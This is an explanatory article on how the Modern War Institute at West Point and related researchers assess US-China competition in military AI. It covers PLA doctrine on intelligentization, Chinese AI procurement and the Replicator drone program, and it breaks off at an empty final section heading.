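# The Modern War Institute at West Point on US-China Competition in Military AI

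## The Modern War Institute and its writing on China and AI

The Modern War Institute (MWI) at West Point is a research center of the United States Military Academy, the college in New York State that trains officers for the US Army. Since 2022 it has published a report, a collection of articles, a journal issue and much web commentary on artificial intelligence in war, some of it about the rivalry between the United States and China. The authors, mainly officers and civilian scholars, ask how the Chinese armed forces expect to fight with AI, whether American forces can field cheap autonomous weapons fast enough, and how both developments would affect the chance of a war over Taiwan.

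West Point's superintendent approved the idea for the Modern War Institute in December 2014. Its founders complained that the US Army, unmatched in conventional war, had often struggled to adapt to an unfamiliar enemy or a change in the nature of a conflict. The institute is part of the academy's Department of Military Instruction, and cadets are its first audience. Faculty take them on field research, including early trips to Bosnia and Sri Lanka, and use the results in courses and summer training. The institute also has conferences, a website, a journal and a podcast for the wider Army and the public.

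### Authors and disclaimer

The Modern War Institute (MWI) website accepts articles from current and former members of the military and the intelligence community, from scholars and from non-Americans, according to MWI's *Submission Guidelines*. The editors particularly want work from people in uniform. Articles run from 600 to 2,500 words and use hyperlinks instead of footnotes. MWI's newer Modern War Journal publishes research papers of up to 5,000 words and is open to "any person in any field," according to MWI's *About the Journal*. MWI also appoints research fellows each year, who are unpaid volunteers and live elsewhere. MWI's *2026 Call for Fellows* requires them to write one short article for MWI, draft a longer one for the journal and review another author's submission. Most of the writing is therefore short, and authors can seldom document an argument fully in 2,500 words.

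MWI prints a notice under its articles, and under collections such as *The MWI Autonomy Papers* (2026), stating that it "does not screen articles to fit a particular editorial agenda, nor endorse" them. It calls itself a forum where professionals share opinions. It also states that the views are the authors' own and not the official position of the academy, the Department of the Army or the Department of Defense.

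Writing "MWI argues that" is nearly always a mistake. A captain's article about Chinese AI is that captain's opinion. Another author may contradict it a week later, and neither would be departing from an institutional position. MWI does select what it publishes, because it receives far more submissions than it has room for. Its staff also choose the themes of its conferences, journal issues and fellowships, so they have a large say in which questions authors take up, if not in the answers.

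The Modern War Institute's staff occasionally publish their own views. In the introduction they wrote to the collection *The MWI Autonomy Papers*, they called unmanned systems "no longer niche capabilities" and predicted that these systems would be decisive in every future major war. That is a sweeping forecast, given that they based it mostly on one summer's interviews and visits in Germany, Poland and Ukraine.

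### Basic terms

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese military writers divide its modernization into three stages:

- Mechanization is the equipping of forces with tanks, aircraft, modern ships and other powered machines.
- Informatization is the linking of those machines through sensors, networks and data, so that units share a picture of the battlefield and can strike precisely.
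- Intelligentization is the building of AI into weapons, command and operations.

*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, points out that the stages overlap. Bassler and Noon (2022) write in *China's Ambitions for AI-Driven Future Warfare* that the PLA announced in 2020 that it had achieved mechanization. By then its planners were already writing about AI. An analyst quoted in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) traces "intelligentized warfare" in China's official defense white papers back to 2019. The term means the kind of war PLA writers expect once AI is part of the forces on all sides, while intelligentization is the process of getting there. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*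 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and its Central Military Commission. The PLA considers it essential to matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century.

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some or all of a task without continuous human control. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, describe autonomy in layers, rather than as the all-or-nothing property people often imagine. Their example is Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack with more than a hundred drones. Human operators assigned the drones their tasks and launched them, then software handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of each other's way. One writer may call such an attack "autonomous" and another "remotely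 controlled" with the same facts in mind, so these labels can be misleading in comparisons of American and Chinese drones.

Attritable systems are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, popularized the word in August 2023 when she announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years. She argued that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Japan Times (2023) reported that she described the new systems in her speech as "less expensive" and quicker to update, with fewer people in the line of fire. Hicks later wrote a history of the initiative with Aaron Sherman in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026).

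Price alone may be too narrow a test of whether a drone is expendable. A contributor to Small Wars Journal (2026) objects that losing an unmanned system has political, industrial and informational consequences beyond the cost of the airframe, since modern drones depend on elaborate sensors and communications networks. On this account, those consequences may be unacceptable to a commander even when the loss of the drone itself is not. The objection is strongest for more capable machines, because a small drone with a camera and a warhead is much closer to expendable in the ordinary sense.

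Mission command is the US Army's practice of stating the intent of an operation and leaving subordinates to decide how to achieve it. It is meant to let junior leaders act when orders come late or incomplete. Army doctrine lists seven principles of mission command, including mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. AI could help by giving junior leaders a better picture of the battle. It could also do harm if officers get used to waiting for the software's recommendation, or if senior commanders use their own improved view of the battle to make decisions they would otherwise have left to subordinates. Several MWI authors regard mission command as an American advantage and write about AI mainly as something that could strengthen or weaken it.

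Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender instead threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. For Taiwan, denial means persuading Chinese leaders that an invasion fleet would not get across the strait. One proposal is the "hellscape," a defense that fills the strait with drones, mines and missiles. In *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, Hutto (2026) asks whether it would work.

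### Publications on China and AI

*Beyond COVID* (Wortzel 2022), released on 7 October 2022, is the MWI publication that deals most directly with Chinese thinking and the oldest of the main ones. Larry Wortzel, who wrote it, was a retired US Army colonel who had served two tours as a military attaché in Beijing and had directed the Strategic Studies Institute at the US Army War College. He worked from recent Chinese texts, many of them by authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National Defense University. Both institutions are about as authoritative as published Chinese sources get, because the academy writes for the staff of the Central Military Commission and the university educates officers on their way to becoming generals and admirals. Wortzel found that the PLA expected biotechnology and intelligentization together to transform war. The report came out several weeks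 before the public release of ChatGPT, so it is evidence of what Chinese officers thought before the current generation of AI models.

The Modern War Institute published *The Autonomy Papers* on 14 January 2026, one day after a conference at West Point on autonomy in future war. The collection contains 17 articles that had already appeared on the institute's website: six on AI, four on unmanned systems, four on defending against unmanned systems, and three on cyber and electronic warfare. China appears in none of the titles, while Ukraine appears in two, Iran in one, and Iraq and Syria together in one.

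Some of the articles are also much older than the date on the cover suggests. *Battlefield Drones and the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine* (Bendett and Kirichenko, 2025) first appeared on 10 January 2025, a year before the collection, which is a long time in that war. Jules Hurst's guide to AI for defense professionals, which opens the volume, appears to be older still, since none of its dated links is later than June 2020. Hurst writes that algorithms cannot reliably generalize beyond their training conditions. That was a reasonable summary of the image classifiers he had in mind, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026. His advice to find out how accurate a system is before relying on it has aged much better.

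The second issue of the Modern War Journal, the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), is dated Winter 2026 and consists of new writing. Its 26 items include interviews with two generals and a former secretary of veterans affairs. Five items are about the war in Ukraine or the Ukrainian drone forces. In another, Joshua Suthoff argues for an armored reconnaissance regiment in the Pacific, and one is about deterrence between India and Pakistan. Most of the rest are about the US Army and its equipment, officers and staff work. Again no title mentions China, and the editors note that the contents are the authors' personal opinions, not an official position of MWI.

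Titles are a crude measure, since an article about mission command may also discuss China at length. The journal's opening article, by Adam Ropelewski, discusses Israeli, Ukrainian and Russian uses of AI in combat but has only one sentence on China. It notes that China's reported efforts range from strategic planning to tactical targeting and that China has not yet used them on a battlefield. That lack of combat use partly explains the imbalance, because American officers can visit Ukraine's backers, interview participants and watch what the drones do, while for the PLA they have to rely on documents, exercises and inference.

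Most of the institute's direct writing on China appears in its web commentary. Captain Kyle Dotterrer (2026), a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, addressed the AI competition itself in *You Can’t Stockpile AI*, published on 17 March 2026. He accepts that the United States leads but argues that its lead will not last. He compares AI with the atomic bomb, which only nine countries have built, even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, because governments can withhold enriched uranium. He sees no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since researchers publish their methods, companies release models that anyone can download, and the chips are sold commercially. Export controls on the best chips have proved leaky and politically short-lived.

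Dotterrer reasons that if neither country can keep an idea to itself, the advantage goes to the one with the computing power, skilled people and organization to put a model into service first. He writes that the United States has over 4,000 data centers to China's roughly 400, but that China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity. He also cites a count in which the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent.

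These figures describe two civilian economies, but Dotterrer's conclusion is about how many AI systems each military has in service, which the figures do not show. He relies on Shannon Vaughn, a fellow at FPRI, for the claim that China has built its institutions to move technology quickly from companies to the armed forces, and he gives no count of fielded Chinese systems. His argument that ideas spread fast is well supported, but the claim that the PLA adopts them faster than the Pentagon needs Chinese evidence.

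Other commentary approaches China through Taiwan or particular weapons. Arostegui (2026), in *Systems Over Steel*, wrote on 19 June about how the PLA hopes to help amphibious armor survive drones. Two more articles, *The Corcyra Dilemma* and *Is Taiwan Preparing for a Long War?*, concern what happens if deterrence fails and how ready the island is for a long fight. At least as much commentary covers AI inside the US Army. Burak Oktenli alone published three articles between June and November 2026. Oktenli (2026), in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?*, discusses who holds authority when AI-assisted planning tools begin to trigger actions.

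Of eight articles that MWI published between 6 and 17 March 2026, only Dotterrer's was directly about American and Chinese AI, while two began with drones in Ukraine and another with the Russian navy. Eight is a tiny sample, but the longer record shows a similar balance. *The MWI Ukraine Papers*, a collection published in September 2025, reports almost a hundred MWI articles and podcasts on the war in Ukraine since 2022. There is no comparable collection on China and AI. Anyone who uses MWI's work on drones to think about Taiwan is therefore mostly applying lessons from a land war to a strait about a hundred miles wide.

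The balance began to shift in 2026. MWI chose "Preventing War in the Indo-Pacific" as the theme for that year's fellows, and the 16 fellows include Suthoff and Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology. MWI's program for the September conference, *Deterrence in the Pacific* (2026), listed five panels, including panels on competition with China, the PLA and deterring an invasion across the strait, but none had AI in its title. The journal's next winter issue has the same theme as the conference. MWI's flyer, *The 2026 Modern War Conference* (2026), set a submission deadline of 30 November, so the issue most likely to put China at the center of the journal is still to come.

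MWI's authors draw on three kinds of evidence about US-China competition in military AI. Some, like Wortzel, read what Chinese officers publish, which can establish what the PLA intends. Others use the records and experience of American programs and units, and the records can establish what US forces have managed to field. A third group reasons about strategy, often with Ukraine or an older war as the example, and the strength of these arguments depends on their assumptions about how leaders in Beijing and Washington would react.

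## What Chinese military writings say about AI in war

Chinese officers write at length in textbooks, newspapers and engineering journals about how AI will change war. PLA units also publish some of their purchase requests. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), who studied Chinese articles on "intelligent warfare" for the American research organization CNA, write that the PLA imagines a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. Most of the Chinese writing is about the future, which makes it hard to tell what Chinese forces can do now.

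### Wortzel's reading of Chinese doctrine

*Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare* (Wortzel, 2022) is the full text of the report that MWI announced as *Beyond COVID*. Wortzel relied most heavily on *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook published by either the Academy of Military Science or the National Defense University, depending on the edition. He worked mainly from the university's 2017 edition and found no substantive difference on his subjects in the 2020 edition. He also used *The New High Ground for War* (2017) by Zhang Shibo, a retired lieutenant general and former president of the university, and two books by Colonel Du Chao, who had taught at an army academy in Nanjing. His other sources included articles in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper.

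Wortzel bases his case that these texts are authoritative mostly on who publishes and reads them. The National Defense University assigned the textbook to its students, and Wortzel compares it to an American joint doctrine note on strategy. On a visit in 2018, he saw Zhang's book grouped with the course readings in the bookstores of both institutions. The case is weaker for the individual authors. Wortzel acknowledges that Xi Jinping promoted neither Zhang nor Du after the 2016 military reorganization, and a regional military press published Du's books.

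The PLA also may not have had an official doctrine of AI warfare for the textbook to express. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan, and called the theorists' writings "not authoritative." Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, still found no official guidance on the PLA's concepts for intelligentized warfare. The textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its future generals about strategy overall, but what it says about AI is closer to informed opinion.

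These texts connect AI with biotechnology because both can change how well people fight. Zhang suggests that genetic engineering and links between people and machines could reinforce each other in improving soldiers' performance. PLA writers also treat enemy soldiers' judgment and morale as targets. The 2017 textbook calls the biological field a new territory for national security and biotechnology an emerging form of strategic power.

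Much of this writing reflects fear of the United States. PLA authors generally agree that Americans are researching biological weapons and that the research threatens China. The Chinese government says it upholds the treaty banning such weapons, and Wortzel found no open discussion of the PLA using them. He is still wary because the PLA's doctrine of "active defense" combines a defensive posture with offensive action, and he thinks defensive research could quickly become offensive.

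AI takes up only about three of the report's 21 pages, and most of the evidence on it comes from 2020 articles in PLA Daily. One describes "cognitive confrontation," an effort to weaken an enemy's decision-making and will to resist while strengthening one's own. In another, two officers argue that AI will help commanders reach a common understanding of a complex battle faster. They build on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of decision-making in combat. Wu Mingwen wants algorithms to coordinate large numbers of drones in "decapitation" attacks on an enemy's leader or command system. He expects AI to turn the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, into a "kill network" of many dispersed weapons working together.

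Wortzel takes the PLA's hopes for AI and biotechnology seriously. The textbook's section on AI refers to "two bombs and one satellite," China's Cold War program to build nuclear weapons, the means to deliver them, and satellites. In his experience, Chinese officers who praise a rival's technology are implicitly asking for the same. He wants Congress to restrict Pentagon funding for joint research with Chinese entities on AI, cognition and biology, and he wants the US Army to add to its two brigades for defense against chemical, biological and nuclear attack. He also proposes confidence-building measures with China, modeled on the inspections he took part in under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty.

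The report shows that prominent PLA writers connect AI with biotechnology, but not how common the connection is, because Wortzel chose his texts by hand and did not count how many make it. Some of his evidence is also weaker than it appears. He attributes conclusions about biological threats to two working groups, one at each institution, but cites the same 2008 article for both.

### Later studies of PLA publications

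In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Colonel Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese officer, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found that 132 of them discussed the military use of AI. Of these, 40 dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with operations to influence how people think and 10 with battlefield awareness. He does not list biotechnology among the uses, although brain-computer interfaces come up in passing.

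Some of these writers expect AI to take over command in phases. First, a commander would ask a language model about similar past wars. Later, models would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. They think this phase is likely partly because of AI's exam scores and partly because AlphaZero, a program, mastered the board game Go solely by playing against itself. But Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and can be played millions of times. Other PLA Daily writers raise the related problem that data from a real battlefield is unlabeled, incomplete and full of enemy deception.

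Takagi finds that the PLA understands the dangers well. The articles discuss biased training data, weapons that escape human control, unintended first strikes and crises that move too fast for politicians. He argues that the PLA is betting on AI anyway because it expects entirely new forms of war that will make many present problems irrelevant, just as horse manure was a serious problem in London until cars replaced carriages. This reasoning only works if the new form of war arrives. Takagi offers a cautionary precedent in the air power theorists of the 1920s, who believed that bombing alone could make a country surrender.

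Wang and colleagues at RAND covered a later period, from January 2024 to July 2025. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces, drawing on 16 journals with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. These writings are much more practical than those in Takagi's sample. PLA engineers write about detecting and tracking targets, guiding missiles, merging data from different sensors, coordinating drones and keeping communications working. Two authors from an air defense brigade describe a system that would issue a live list of targets. Software would then assign each target to a suitable weapon, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers, so the weapon would not be chosen in advance.

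The RAND researchers found reports from several regions of China that PLA units were using AI to manage supplies and warehouses. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI for faster decision loops and cooperation among many machines, with no evidence of concrete applications. They do cite a state television program from January 2026, after their sample ended, which reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. This research demonstration falls far short of showing that a combat unit could do the same while an enemy jams its signals.

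Wang and colleagues also judged that the AI models of late 2025 were well suited to finding and classifying targets but too brittle for full tactical autonomy. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their judgment is a poor guide to what the PLA could build next.

Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59, including 20 by PLA-affiliated authors, that discussed obstacles to military AI. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, protecting networks, and testing systems well enough to trust them. Bresnick thinks they probably didn't misrepresent the technology deliberately, because they were writing for other Chinese experts, but he allows that they may have censored themselves.

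RAND found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or uncontrolled AI, but Takagi and Bresnick both found Chinese writers worrying about how AI could start or widen a war. The choice of sources probably explains part of this difference, because a paper on missile guidance would not normally discuss diplomatic crises. It can't explain all of it, because RAND also searched PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. Wang and colleagues say they cannot determine the reason, but one possibility they raise is that the PLA confines such discussion to classified or internal journals.

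### What the PLA asks for and buys

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied PLA purchasing instead. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a language model to help identify and translate more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

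Much of what they found matches the theory. Decision-making was the most common use of AI in Takagi's count, and PLA units asked for software to forecast political events from news and social media, help commanders plan a response and combine intelligence about targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect ships and submarines, an area in which the PLA fears American superiority. Even the "cognitive confrontation" of Wortzel's 2020 article has a counterpart in the PLA's requests for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and for a language model to analyze the targets of influence operations.

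Some of this led to contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones reorganizes its mission. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. The number of notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

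However, the spending is modest compared with the rhetoric. McFaul and colleagues found prices for 2,090 of the awards, which total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and many projects with deadlines of three to six months, which they interpret as experimentation. The requests they describe are mainly for sensors, software and aids to human commanders. None would put AI in charge of a campaign, which the boldest PLA Daily writers expect to happen.

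Much of what the PLA seeks to buy is also mundane and gets little attention in the theorists' accounts of future war. One request for a base security system included over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for a tool to search phone payment records for signs of gambling, possibly by the PLA's own soldiers.

None of this tests Wortzel's main claim, which is about AI and biotechnology. CSET excluded medical systems from its definition of an AI-related purchase, and none of RAND's 16 journals is devoted to medicine or biology, so the lack of evidence in these studies does not show that the PLA has lost interest. Takagi's survey could have picked up the connection and found little of it, but it covered only one newspaper in one year.

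### Centralized command and mission command

Xi has criticized parts of the PLA for "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a battlefield situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Wortzel suggests that the PLA is interested in automated decisions because AI may compensate for these failings and for a rigid party system that favors instruction from the top over individual thinking. If so, AI might only repair existing weaknesses, without giving the PLA a new advantage. Probasco and colleagues likewise think that decision aids may appeal to the PLA because it does not trust its officers' judgment.

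Colonel Adam Ropelewski sees this distrust as an American advantage. In the Modern War Institute's journal, he argues that mission command gives the US Army trusted and empowered junior leaders, and that adversaries who cannot trust their subordinates with better technology will stay at a disadvantage. He wants AI to improve leaders' understanding and reduce their workload while leaving critical decisions to them. He cites recent exercises in which soldiers tested new systems in the field and told developers what had failed as evidence of the Army's strength. Because officers could come to defer to the software, he suggests that the Army's combat training centers assess how much units rely on it.

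His evidence about China is thin. He cites a 2024 article in Military Review for the PLA's turn to intelligentization, and Elsa Kania's June 2019 congressional testimony for the claim that the party limits the integration of AI to protect its political control. He describes no exercise in which Chinese units used AI and does not compare how the two armies perform with it.

Ropelewski does not address an obvious objection. If software helps a mediocre officer judge a situation and choose a sensible plan, it repairs the weakness on which the American advantage depends. But senior PLA commanders might use AI to direct their subordinates even more closely. Their units could then do well while the network is working and badly once jamming cuts them off.

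PLA authors disagree about how much to leave to AI. Some in Takagi's sample think it could surpass most commanders. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that AI cannot take responsibility, so success depends on users who ask the right questions and understand its limits. Other PLA researchers propose standard courses in AI, or temporary postings to big civilian construction projects that use it. Some warn of "information cocoons," in which commanders overlook whatever the software leaves out, a worry similar to Ropelewski's about American officers.

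An army that distrusts its officers and centralizes control over them can still delegate a lot to its drones, at least in theory. Wu's kill network has decentralized nodes, and some of the writers in Takagi's sample want swarms that organize themselves like flocks of birds.

Like Ropelewski, Burdette et al. (2026) think that mission command and AI go well together. Their RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that US forces look for uses of AI that exploit mission command, as well as mass, deception and cyber resilience. But the report is a preliminary assessment and does not test the idea.

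For now the American advantage is an assumption. It is a reasonable one, because the PLA's own newspaper has printed complaints about PLA officers, although the article Wortzel cites for the "five incapables" dates from 2015. Testing it would mean comparing units that use the same software, to see whether those with delegated authority get more out of it than tightly controlled ones, including when communications fail.

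### What the sources can show about capability

Doctrine shows what the PLA teaches its officers and which problems it hopes technology will solve. Doctrine changes slowly, and neither edition of the textbook that Wortzel compared could describe systems the PLA has bought since 2020.

Newspaper articles show what the party wants its soldiers to think about. Takagi's 132 articles are a good measure of attention, but they don't show whether any of the systems work. Wang and colleagues warn that news reports lean toward propaganda and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses. Engineering papers are a little better as evidence of capability, because somebody has at least worked on the algorithm. Nobody has yet established how often the ideas in these journals reach units in the field.

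Purchase notices are better evidence of intent than the newspapers, since a buyer has to specify what it wants and, if it awards a contract, commit money to a named supplier. As Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, the notices don't show whether the supplier delivered or the product worked. CSET also saw only public documents, which presumably omit the most sensitive programs, so the $535.5 million could be far below what the PLA spends on AI. The newspapers probably make the PLA look more advanced than it is, but secrecy in purchasing could hide real progress.

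More direct evidence is scarce. China displayed unmanned systems at its military parade in September 2025, which proves that it has the hardware but not that the machines can coordinate an attack. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking field tests, exercises and deployments and comparing them with the journals. Exercises are also worth watching because they are one of the few ways the PLA can collect the realistic data its engineers say they lack.

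## What Replicator and the adoption of AI by US forces show

American military programs are easier to check than Chinese ones because Congress and reporters keep asking what the money bought. Replicator is especially easy to check because its founders publicly said how many systems it would deliver and by when. Outsiders can compare that promise with what reached the troops.

### How Replicator worked

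On 28 August 2023, Hicks announced a target of "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* reported. China had an advantage in numbers, but there was also a problem with procurement. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon kept developing promising prototypes and then failing to buy them in quantity, a gap that defense officials call a "valley of death." American manufacturers were also weak, since the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts.

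Hicks had seen officials dilute earlier reforms, so she kept the plan quiet. Her staff called it a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing." The charter she circulated for approval described a way to close one military gap at a time but left out the name Replicator and the decision to start with attritable drones. Her speech then committed the Pentagon to the plan before opponents could organize and before anyone had chosen a system.

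The selection began with the regional commands, above all Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China. They stated what they needed, and the military services nominated systems that were already in development. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, worked out how many of each system the manufacturers could build and at what price. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired a quarterly meeting to remove obstacles. These steps normally happen in sequence and can take one to two years. The Replicator teams carried them out at the same time, and Hicks approved the first group of systems shortly before Christmas 2023.

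The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it selected. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, and three other aerial drones. It also lists an underwater vehicle, the Dive-LD, as reportedly selected. Hicks approved a second group in the summer of 2024, with more emphasis on software that would let different kinds of machines work together. By November, more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

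Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. She and Sherman give the cost as about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, which looks like a mistake, because $500 million a year out of more than $800 billion is closer to 0.06 percent. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to shift existing funds, $200 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2024 and a $500 million request for fiscal 2025. The program relied on the normal budget process, but Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

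In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to protect bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. It had less to do with China than the first phase. Austin was worried about Iranian drones in the Middle East, and small drones had also appeared over American bases at home. The Pentagon reportedly chose finalists in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). The next month Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, moved the phase's resources to a new counter-drone task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

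### What had arrived by August 2025

The Pentagon promised thousands of systems by August 2025, but the Congressional Research Service cites a former defense official who said it had fielded only hundreds by that summer. Hicks and Sherman cite a former DIU official, probably the same person, who said that "hundreds" had arrived when he left in June and that "thousands more" were on contract. The best public evidence about this billion-dollar program may therefore be one former official's recollection of its status two months before the deadline.

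Hicks says the program was on track when she left office in January 2025, but she and Sherman concede that they do not know whether it met its goal. It probably did not, because units received their first systems around May 2024, and to get from hundreds to multiple thousands by the end of August 2025, manufacturers would have had to deliver several times as many systems in two months as they had in the previous year. They may well have reached the number later. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands. Hicks and Sherman treat this as an endorsement, but an official might also say it about a program that was running late.

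Some experts expected trouble from the start. Clark (2023), of the Hudson Institute, complained to a House subcommittee that officials had said little about Replicator beyond the plan to field thousands of systems. Another witness, Bill Greenwalt, thought the Pentagon's purchasing system could move fast enough only in very limited circumstances. The Center for a New American Security was more supportive, testifying that the effort was necessary because the rising cost of ships and aircraft had left the United States with fewer and fewer of them (CNAS, 2023).

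The founders and the critics disagree about what went wrong. Hicks and Sherman blame much of the difficulty on Congress's broken budget process. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine whose publisher favors a more restrained foreign policy, reports that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them, and that officials struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. Hicks's team had concluded before the launch that enough mature technology existed. Most of the list is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many systems were chosen too early. But late budgets cannot explain why the software was hard to find, and without it each drone would have needed its own operator's attention.

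The target was also modest by the standards of the war in Ukraine, where observers estimated that Ukrainian forces were using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month. The comparison is a little unfair, since an underwater vehicle costs far more than a small quadcopter. Range matters more for a war with China. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems can fly far enough, and in bad enough weather, to be useful in the Pacific. In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into such questions.

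Beijing noticed the program. Within days of the speech, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on it with a hologram of Hicks, and Chinese commentators later dismissed the plan as "wishful thinking." These reactions do not show whether the PLA changed its own plans in response.

### The programs that followed

When the two years were up, the Pentagon moved Replicator's first phase from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, DAWG concentrates on larger attack drones, while a separate program, Drone Dominance, buys small ones. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It should begin work in October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary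 laws, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

That makes three changes in a little over a year. Hicks and Sherman warn that most reforms fail because leaders stop paying attention to execution, and every new organization spends its first months hiring people and sorting out who is in charge. Still, the Pentagon is now trying to buy far more drones than Hicks proposed.

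Drone Dominance holds competitions, called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly manufacturers' drones and the best performers win orders. The first led to orders for about 30,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second. The drones are improving quickly. Only 24 percent of those in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometers, while all 11 models that operators tested at long distance in the second reached 15. A 15-kilometer range would help an infantry company a great deal, but it is less than a tenth of the width of the Taiwan Strait.

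| Program | Planned | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, first phase | Multiple thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds delivered by June 2025, thousands more on contract |
| Replicator 2 | Rapid improvement in defenses against small drones | First purchase announced in January 2026 |
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 drones by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered after the first Gauntlet, about 60,000 more planned after the second |

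Most of the drones in the last row have only been ordered or planned, so they should not be compared directly with Replicator's deliveries. The machines are also very different. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, cites an Army announcement of about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. If Replicator's $1 billion had bought 5,000 systems, they would have averaged $200,000 each, including the software. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 is far larger, at $53.6 billion, but only $16.9 billion of that is for buying unmanned systems. Much of the rest is for logistics and shooting down hostile drones.

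Did Replicator make these later programs possible? Hicks and Sherman are confident that it helped lay the foundation, and they cite press reports that other Pentagon efforts now use its approach. I would be cautious about giving it much of the credit, because

 the war in Ukraine was pushing every army in the same direction, and Pentagon officials had themselves drawn on Ukraine's experience when they designed Replicator.

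The program record is a good guide to how fast the Pentagon can buy things, but not to who is ahead. The PLA is not known to have set a public target of this kind that it could be seen to miss, so American delays are bound to look worse by comparison. The Chinese contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted cover many kinds of AI, so they do not provide a comparable measure. American officials do not provide one either. In the Pentagon statement reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a spokesman says that adversaries "collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year," which does not separate China from countries such as Russia that are using up drones in a war.

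### Suthoff's drone corps

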